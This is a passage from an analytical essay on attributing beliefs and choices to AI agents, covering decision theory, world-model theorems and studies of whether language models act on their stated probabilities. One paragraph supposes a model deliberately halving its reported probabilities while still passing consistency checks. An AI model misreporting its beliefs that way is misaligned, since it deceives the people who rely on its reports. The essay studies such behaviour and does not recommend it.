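An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating what it would get by doing so means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be bad. Suppose a robot almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will associate going right with being damaged, expect a disaster on that path and keep going left. In *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a foolish reason. The agent uses a circular argument to conclude that crossing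 would be a sign of its own insanity and would destroy the bridge, so it doesn't cross.

A programmer could make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what happens. This often works, but an action taken by surprise can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. It might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who could read its code would not hire it if its policy were to steal.

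### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a stranger remedy, which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of choice for agents whose world may contain copies or predictions of them.) Before working out the results of its actions, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take a particular action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

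To see why it works, assume the agent's formal system proves only true statements. The system then can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would respond to that proof by taking the $10, making the statement false. Now suppose the system proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". It can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" from the world's code. The agent can't get both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent won't take the $10, which we have just ruled out. The misleading proof therefore doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10.

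The rule has drawbacks. Slepnev's agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a proof exists, and no real computer has one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, complains that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would necessarily keep the rule, and finds no easy way to extend it to agents that use probabilities. The rule could also be dangerous if the formal system contained a mistake, because a robot that wrongly proved it would not drive off a bridge would then drive off it.

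Even so, Benson-Tilsen proves that the simple agents he studies, which know the order in which they search for proofs, need some version of this trick. No other search order guarantees them the best available result.

Slepnev's agent has the complete code of a deterministic world, including its own code, and the rule only keeps it from proving in advance which action it won't take. This is a mechanical form of epistemic openness, since the agent's code doesn't represent any belief about freedom and the agent doesn't need one.

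### Do chess programs have free will?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that an ordinary chess program already had a simple kind of free will. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides the program's decision into two steps. The program first lists possible moves and works out what would follow from each, then makes the move whose result it ranks highest. The list includes moves it will never make, although its code and the position on the board determine which move it will choose.

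Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a program works like this. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each in a table. A program that looked up its moves could play exactly like one that compared them, but McCarthy says only the second would have free will in his sense. Ken Thompson built tables of this kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

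Testing an agent in new situations can help tell the two methods apart. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right, sending a prize through six baffles, each of which the experimenter can set in two ways. Depending on the settings, the prize goes to the ape or to a rival. There are 64 combinations, so the experimenter could train the ape on 32 and test it on the others. An ape that had only memorised the first 32 answers would do no better than chance on the rest. If the ape succeeded, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the prize's path. The experimenter would need to rule out simple shortcuts, such as looking only at the last baffle.

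McCarthy's kind of free will doesn't require the program to know that it has choices. He thought a system would need further machinery to think about its own freedom, and still more to praise or blame. So the chess program treats its moves as open but has no belief that it is free.

In 2012 the physicist Seth Lloyd proposed what he called a Turing test for free will. The test is whether something makes decisions, uses reasoning that can refer to itself, can model its own behaviour at least partly, and can predict its own decisions. Lloyd argued that anything that meets the first three criteria but cannot predict its own decisions will tend to believe that it has free will, even in a deterministic world.

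He explains the last answer using the theory of computation. No general method can predict every decision of a reasoner that can consult the prediction, because the reasoner could then do the opposite. Often, the reasoner also cannot find out what it will decide any faster than by going through the reasoning.

This may explain why people feel free, but a machine could pass the test without having any belief about freedom. A scheduling program might decide which task to run, keep a rough model of its own workload and be unable to predict what it will do next. It would have something like belief (a), that it doesn't yet know what it will do. To believe that it was free, it would also have to represent its ignorance as freedom, and Lloyd's four questions don't test for that.

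### Free will as the best explanation

Christian List has applied his account of human free will to AI systems. If we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent that makes choices, he thinks it has free will in a useful sense, even if its algorithms are deterministic.

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some systems already meet a standard of this kind. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager uses a language model to choose its next task and write code for it, and saves working code for reuse. Martela holds that we need to treat Voyager as having goals and making choices to understand and predict what it does, and that it therefore has what he calls functional free will.

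McCarthy's table is a problem for this approach. We can usefully explain a noughts-and-crosses program's play by saying "It is trying to win and chose the corner to block my line", whether the program compares moves or looks them up. If a useful explanation of this kind is enough for free will, both programs have it. List could reply that anyone who opened the program that looks moves up would find a better explanation in the table. But then whether a system has free will depends on how it works inside as well as on how people can explain its behaviour, and it is much harder to see how a language model produces its answers than to read a table.

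Another objection is that Voyager's designers gave it the aim of exploring. Martela could answer that people didn't choose their basic wants either, which is a fair defence of functional free will but won't satisfy a free-will sceptic. In any case, List and Martela ask whether machines have a kind of freedom, and Voyager could have it without believing that it does.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

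In experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view in the essay. The effect is stronger when they think they chose to write it, and weak or absent when someone ordered them to. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, would do the same.

In the main experiment, the researchers had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. They then asked it to rate Putin on four questions, telling it to ignore the essay and give its true view. In half of the 900 trials, they told the model what to write. In the other half, they told it that it could freely choose which side to write about, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher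 numbers more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Told what to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice widened the gap between the two sides by about a third, from 1.76 to 2.32. Lehr and colleagues also had another language model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they left open how closely the process resembles the human one.

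Most of the gap appeared even without a choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues suggest that this part may arise because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a favourable essay makes favourable ratings more likely. They think this can't explain the extra effect of choice, but it might, because the offer of a choice is also part of the text. In human writing, people who choose to praise a politician probably like him more than people who have to, and a model that had learned this pattern could continue it without any sense of self.

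A further experiment could test whether the effect requires a sense of self. The model would read an essay, be told that someone else wrote it either freely or under orders, and then give its own ratings of Putin. If the stranger's free choice shifted the ratings as much as the model's own supposed choice did, the effect would come from the wording and would not require a sense of self. If only the model's own choice mattered, Lehr and colleagues would have a better case. They would also need to try other topics and newer models, since one model's ratings of one politician are a narrow basis for a claim about selfhood.

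Even that result wouldn't show that the model believes it is free. A person who denies free will can still tell an order from a request, and her opinion of Putin might shift only after the request.

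## What does competent behaviour prove about a machine's picture of the world?

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when a room is a degree below the chosen temperature, and off when it is a degree above. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to such a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

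McCarthy admitted that he chose this example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. Nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but McCarthy found them useful when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water when it "tried" to.

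Describing a program in terms of beliefs is more useful when the program is complicated. Even someone who has all of its code may be unable to observe its current state, or may find a simulation a billion times too slow. "It thinks the file is already saved" may then be the quickest accurate description of a fault.

McCarthy didn't think behaviour alone could define belief, because people can hide what they believe, for example by being too polite to say they think you thick-headed. He preferred to judge a whole set of ascribed beliefs by whether they are fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information and account for what the machine does. He expected that two very different sets would almost never pass, just as a coded message almost never has two different solutions unless it is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann's result counts against this comparison, although McCarthy did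 include the kind of assumption they asked for, that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.

### Acting as though it had seen the ice

Ward and colleagues gave a more exact definition in a 2023 paper on deception by AI systems. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it, a system believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition was false. Ward and colleagues call this "acceptance", but they don't mean a working assumption, such as a lawyer's assumption that her client is innocent.

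Suppose a delivery robot has a sensor that measures the ice on a pond. The robot crosses when the sensor shows that the ice will hold and goes round when it shows that the ice won't. One morning the sensor is off, and the robot crosses. It is acting as it would if it had observed that the ice would hold, and it would have gone round if it had observed the opposite. By the definition, it believes that the ice will hold.

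The observer can infer what the robot believes without knowing what it wants, by comparing what it does with its sensor off to what it does after each reading. This works as long as the readings don't change what the robot wants. For example, a robot built to sink itself would cross after a reading of thin ice and go round after a reading of thick ice. If it crossed with its sensor off, the observer could conclude that it believed the ice was thin.

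Suppose the next parcel is for a house on the near side of the pond. The robot takes the same path whatever the sensor shows, so the definition doesn't determine whether it believes the ice will hold. The observer would have to send it to the far side to find out. The definition also allows for ignorance. If the robot stops to drill a test hole when its sensor is off, which it wouldn't do after either reading, it believes neither that the ice will hold nor that it won't.

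The definition gives an odd result when a mistake would be very harmful. The woman at the deep pond walked round it although her credence that the ice would hold was 0.99. She would have crossed if she had observed that the ice would hold, and walked round if she had observed that it wouldn't. She therefore acted as though she had observed that it wouldn't hold, so the definition counts her as believing that it wouldn't, although she thought this very unlikely. The definition would attribute the same belief to a cautious robot. To find out what probability the robot acts on, an observer has to offer it a series of choices.

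### An agent that can pursue many goals

The thermostat reacts to the temperature without predicting what the heating will do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise from reacting to the world in this way, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove that an agent able to achieve many different goals can't avoid learning a world model, meaning an internal account of what would follow from each action. (Researchers also use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.)

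The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always has at least two possible actions and can see which state it is in. The probability of each result depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

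The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a list of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest list.

The main assumption is that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

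Let p be the real probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular result. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate of p that is wrong by at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

for any n above 1. The limit shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or masters deeper goals. It applies however engineers built or trained the agent.

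### Ten pushes at a door

The proof is also a procedure for extracting the estimates. Suppose a robot can push a heavy door, which opens with probability 0.7 and otherwise jams. An observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then get the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a green button and then get it to open more than k times. The button it presses shows which result it is trying to get. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k.

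| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red when k reaches 7, so the observer divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability at 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because a perfect robot would switch at 7 for any true probability between 0.645 and 0.741. For nearly perfect agents and large numbers of tries, Richens and colleagues first subtract a half from the count, which would give 0.65 here.

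A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because the robot has to press a button and then, for each try, push the door and get the right result. With n = 21, p = 0.7 and δ = 0, the formula limits the error to 0.145. With 1,000 tries, the limit would be about 0.014. A less capable robot gives a rougher estimate. If it only has to do half as well as the best possible robot, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the limit for ten tries rises to about 0.2.

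Like Ramsey, the observer looks for the point where a choice changes. But the observer sets the robot's goal and assumes the robot pursues it competently, which avoids the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

The competence assumption also means the estimate has to be close to the truth. If the robot acts as if the door opens with probability 0.4, it will switch to red at k = 4, where red succeeds 5 percent of the time and green 95 percent. A robot that chooses this badly counts as competent only if δ is about 0.95 or more, and the theorem guarantees very little when δ is that large.

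To study mistaken beliefs, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the robot does well by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the robot's figure of 0.4. But the observer now assumes that the robot has a world model rather than proving it.

### Testing the procedure

Observers can ask simpler questions by offering the robot a choice between getting the door to open several times in a row and getting it to jam once. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance of three openings in a row is 0.34, the chance of one jam is 0.3, and the chance of four openings in a row is 0.24. A perfect robot would therefore choose three openings over one jam, but one jam over four openings. These two choices alone narrow the probability to between 0.68 and 0.72. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability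 and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that, as the runs get longer, the error with questions of this kind shrinks faster than the limit in the original theorem.

Richens and colleagues used a similar shortcut in an experiment. They simulated a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps through it. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 for goals with a depth of up to 10, and 0.034 for goals with a depth of up to 50. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the average error was 0.157 for goals with a depth of up to 50.

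All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. These agents had explicit world models and used them to choose their actions, so the experiment shows only that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

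Scale is a practical difficulty. Even this small world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and an efficient search with ten tries takes about four questions for each.

### A model that nothing consults

An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. To get through one of two doors on the first push, it only has to know which is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices between such goals put no limit on any of the probabilities. Ramsey could measure a credence from one-off gambles because he varied the value of the prizes, whereas the agent can only achieve these goals or fail.

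For agents that do look further ahead, the theorem concerns what an observer can recover from the policy. A table with eleven entries, "green" for values of k from 0 to 6 and "red" for 7 to 10, would give the same answers about the door as a perfect robot. The observer could recover 0.7 from it, although the table never calculates or uses that number. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

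Whoever wrote the table had to get the information from somewhere, so it is meaningful to say that the table contains it. But the table covers only one door, and the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could list them all. An agent that is competent at all of them therefore probably chooses its actions some other way. This is a good reason to suspect that a very general agent uses something like a model, but it isn't part of the proof.

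The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is a safer word than "need". *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which other AI systems act, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents must have world models. This is correct if "world model" means information that someone could recover from the agent's choices, but the theorem doesn't show that engineers have to build a separate model for the agent to consult.

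Real systems may also be too unreliable for the theorem to apply. A robot might estimate accurately how often the door opens but make mistakes when working out which button is better. The procedure would then underestimate what the robot had learned, though researchers who can examine its internal workings might still find the estimate. Even a competent agent can be ignorant of rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, the error limit for ten tries is 0.01, ten times the probability of the accident, so an agent that treated the accident as impossible could still count as competent.

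Real agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the single guarantee for all goals with a separate one for each action and result. An observer might then establish that a robot has learned how the door behaves, even if it uses lifts very badly.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot could toss a fair coin to choose its button and then do everything else perfectly. It would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, yet an observer could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

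He also extended the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, with a result he calls somewhat counterintuitive. Even if a robot can't see anything that distinguishes one state from another, an observer can still recover the probabilities from its choices, provided the robot is competent. This is because the goals concern what really happens and have no deadline. The robot only has to know which button to press. After pressing it, the robot can move at random until it has pushed the door ten times, and succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern what the robot observes, and that a penalty for taking too long might also undo it.

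### Two models behind the same prescriptions

An observer who has recovered an agent's model of one setting may still not know what the agent will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how much an agent's behaviour in known settings reveals about its behaviour in new ones. They assume that an AI acts on a model of causes and effects, and that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the setting where it learned to make them.

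One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The table gives the share of patients who do well according to two models the AI might have.

| | A | B | A with the second drug | B with the second drug |
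|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that favours B with the drug | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Model that favours A with the drug | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Both models also make the same predictions about how patients do at each natural level of blood pressure. With either model, the AI prescribes B to ordinary patients and gets the results it expects, so nobody can tell from its record which model it has. The models make different predictions for a patient whose blood pressure the drug has changed, but no patient in the record took the drug.

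Behaviour can still rule out some decisions. In this example, only 2 in 5 patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Both do well on B and one does well on A. If the drug is fixed for everyone, the AI could expect as few as 2 in 5 to do well on B and as many as 4 in 5 on A, so an observer can't rule out that it would prescribe A. But suppose 90 percent of patients already had that blood pressure, and that 80 percent of these did well on B and 30 percent on A. The AI would then have to expect at least 72 percent of all patients to do well on B, even if B failed everyone else, and at most 37 percent to do well on A, even if A worked for everyone else. The observer could be sure the AI would not prescribe A.

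Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Watching the AI in more settings narrows the range of models it might have, so the doctors could learn more by first testing it on some patients whose blood pressure they had changed. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not what, its past behaviour rules out no decision. The observer also needs to know roughly what the AI is trying to achieve. If the AI has learned to pursue a different aim that was only correlated with good health in training, the predictions become less certain. They become useless if the observer knows nothing about how that aim relates to good health.

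Some of an AI's beliefs about its own decisions are also hard to recover. By one common definition, a decision harms a patient if she would have done better without it. In the example, choosing B over A can't harm the patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, since they all do well on B. Of the other patients, a third do well on A and a third do well on B. The AI might believe that these are the same patients, so B harms nobody, or that they are different patients, so B harms 1 in 5 of all patients. An observer can't tell which from the results, because each patient gets only one treatment.

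Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if, by its own model, each patient would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. They prove that any record of decisions and results is consistent with an AI that believes this, so an observer can never conclude from the record that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.

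## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

An observer has to use the buttons a robot presses to infer how likely it thinks a door is to open. Anyone can ask a language model for a probability directly, but the model can state a number in one answer and not use it in the next.

Suppose a model puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and then turns down a bet that wins £2 if it rains and loses £1 if it doesn't. By the model's own figure, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 80p, on average. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether models' bets go in the same direction as their stated beliefs, and concluded that the models' confidence and actions do not align.

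A single refused bet reveals little about belief, though. A person might refuse it because she dislikes risk, and a model might refuse it because its training discouraged gambling. Economists avoid this problem by paying people under a rule that rewards honesty, but it is unclear what would count as payment for a language model. A good test of a model's beliefs should therefore work without assumptions about its preferences.

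### Does the decision contain something the number leaves out?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a test of this kind. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain illness. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Unlike a human doctor, who would remember the first answer, the model can't see it, so the stated number can't itself affect the decision. The researchers know which patients actually have the illness, and they run two checks, one on information and one on direction.

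The information check compares patients to whom the model gives the same probability of illness. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 of the 100, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is accurate for the group as a whole, but half of the patients the model diagnoses are ill, compared with one in six of the others. Its decisions must therefore reflect information about these patients that the stated probability leaves out.

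This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's preferences. A model that gave most weight to avoiding missed illnesses would diagnose the illness in all 100 patients, and one that gave most weight to avoiding false alarms would diagnose it in none. A model that chose partly at random might diagnose it in 40, but only about 12 of them would be ill, the same share as in the whole group. For 20 of the 40 to be ill, the model needs information about the patients.

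A model that picked both its numbers and its decisions at random would pass the information check, so the researchers also need the direction check. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Suppose the model can only diagnose or rule out, and it diagnoses 10 percent of patients when its probability is 0.2, 60 percent at 0.5 and 20 percent at 0.8. It fails because it diagnoses fewer patients at 0.8 than at 0.5. When the model can also defer, the researchers don't know in advance how much better or worse deferring is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. They use a computer to search for values of the three actions that would make the choices shift consistently, and the model fails only if there are none.

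The test still assumes that a model's wants concern only the decision and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model preferred not to diagnose heart disease in young people. Young people have less heart disease, so its decisions would carry information about who was ill, and it could fail the information check even if its stated probabilities were sincere. Yamin and colleagues reply that nobody could tell such a preference from a belief by observation, and they choose to count it as part of the belief. This is a mild normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs.

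Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both checks, it behaves on those cases exactly as some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs would. A nearly rational agent may choose with some randomness or tend to stay close to a default choice. Yamin and colleagues add that passing is closer to failing to refute the stated beliefs than to proving that the model has them.

In particular, a model could pass while misreporting on purpose. Suppose it halves every probability before reporting it, and diagnoses an illness whenever its real credence is above 0.5. Halving keeps equal credences equal and higher credences higher, so the model passes both checks. Because it diagnoses whenever the reported number is above 0.25, it looks like a model that reports honestly and treats missing an illness as three times as bad as a false alarm.

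### Four illnesses and four models

Yamin and colleagues ran the checks on four medical tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient records. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used cases simulated from a specialist's account of how symptoms and causes are related. For each task they sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta.

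All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information check. To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill, first from the model's probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error on average, along with the results of the direction check on the four tasks.

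| Model | Drop in error from adding the decision | Direction: clear passes | Direction: undecided | Direction: clear failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The failures on information were often small. Adding the decision clearly improved the predictions in only 8 of the 16 combinations. On diabetes, it made no difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning but cut the error by about 30 percent for Llama. The failures persisted when the researchers rescaled the probabilities to match how often patients were ill, so they weren't just due to probabilities that were too high or too low overall.

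On direction, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

The researchers also asked for each probability again, telling the model that its answer would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed considerably more, so the probabilities it states depend partly on the prompt.

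### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If we treat a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, we can infer its apparent preferences from its decisions. Suppose it rules out an illness when the probability is below 0.1, diagnoses it above 0.8 and defers in between. Let a false alarm have a loss of 1. At 0.8, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.2. The model switches between deferring and diagnosing at this point, so deferring must also have a loss of 0.2. At 0.1, ruling out the illness must have the same expected loss of 0.2, so missing the illness has a loss of 2.

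In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the same tasks and models. Real decisions don't switch so neatly, so they estimated the costs that made each model's decisions most likely. They also asked the models what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs correctly predicts when combined with the stated probabilities. For the last column, they showed the model its own stated probability when asking for the decision, then estimated its costs again.

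| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs recovered from its choices | Recovered, with its probability in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The researchers fitted the recovered costs to these decisions, which gives those costs an advantage. Even so, the models described their own priorities poorly. All of them tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. Some also deferred so often that they seemed to assign almost no cost to deferring.

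The last column suggests that the models can act on a probability they are given, but do so less reliably when they have to form one themselves. But adding a probability also changed the recovered costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When the researchers supplied the correct probabilities instead, the resulting improvements bore little relation to what better information alone would predict. To separate beliefs from wants by changing the evidence, an observer has to assume that the wants stay fixed, but here they apparently changed.

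Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its recovered costs towards the target, but they often stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and a quarter with minimal reasoning.

All of these costs depend on the stated probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors averaging about 10 percent to those probabilities, the typical costs changed by no more than 2.5 percent. A systematic distortion, such as halving every probability, would change the costs more.

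### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, started from interpretationism and asked whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what the model will do. They treated the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each of the model's answers reflects imperfectly, rather than assuming that the probability a model states is its belief.

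The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judged whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

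Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case, one for a probability, two for a rating of how likely the event was, and 13 for a decision. They fitted a simple statistical model in which a higher hidden number always makes each "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour. Wilder argues on his blog that some standard of rationality is unavoidable here, much as Davidson argued about interpreting people.

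The researchers tested the idea by inferring the hidden number for a new case from some of the model's answers and using it to predict the others. For the most capable of the nine language models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

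For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. An observer can therefore learn most of what a strong model will decide in these settings by asking for that one number. The stated probability predicted the decisions of weak models much less well.

The data for some of the weaker models are incomplete. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers, which excluded 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

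### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. In one group, the model had to act if the probability of the event was above 20 percent. In the second version, it had to decide whether to act when failing to act if the event happened was four times as bad as acting if it didn't. In the third, it had to decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The last two versions also have a threshold of 20 percent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The other groups used thresholds of 33, 10 and 5 percent.

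Smolin and Wilder worked out each model's implicit threshold, the probability at which it was equally likely to act or not. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined in detail, this was close to the threshold given in the instructions, whatever form the instructions took. For Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, it varied with the form. Models often needed a higher probability to act on a bet than on an equivalent instruction.

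A model that turns down a good bet at 0.6 may still have a belief that guides its choices. If it accepts the same bet at 0.9, and its other answers rise and fall with the same hidden number, the refusal may show only that it treats bets differently from other questions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Zynda makes a similar point about people, that the order of a person's beliefs may be real even when the exact numbers aren't.

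They also fitted their statistical model on two of the forms and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable language models but became much worse for the others. Observers can therefore use what they learn about a strong model's decisions in one setting to predict its decisions in another, but they have to study a weak model afresh in each setting.

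### Different reasoning, different belief

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This process is partly random, so the same question can produce different chains. In the game Werewolf, for example, a model might focus on a player's suspicious vote in one run and put the probability that he is the werewolf at 0.7, but focus on how well he defended a friend in another run and put it at 0.4.

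Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's chain of reasoning affects its answers in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases in each domain, had the model produce five chains of reasoning about each case, and asked for the probability five times after each chain. About half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for a given case came from differences between the chains. A model's probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they came from the same chain, but they usually did so to some extent even when they came from different chains. A model's opinion about a case therefore seems to come partly from its training and the facts of the case, and partly from the reasoning it happened to do.

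This finding affects how we should interpret failures on the information check. Suppose a radiologist estimates the risk from a scan on Monday, forgets her estimate, and looks at the scan again on Tuesday to decide whether to operate. She notices slightly different things each day, so her decision will carry some information that her estimate didn't, even if she acts exactly on what she believes at the time. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so some of their models may likewise have failed the check while acting on their beliefs.

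### Reading a belief from inside the model

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b play a game on a nine-by-nine grid, where the player has to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

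As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Okcu and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to predict from these numbers where the player was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Each probe gives a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers took these probabilities together as an estimate of the model's belief. They then inferred from the model's moves how much it seemed to value each position.

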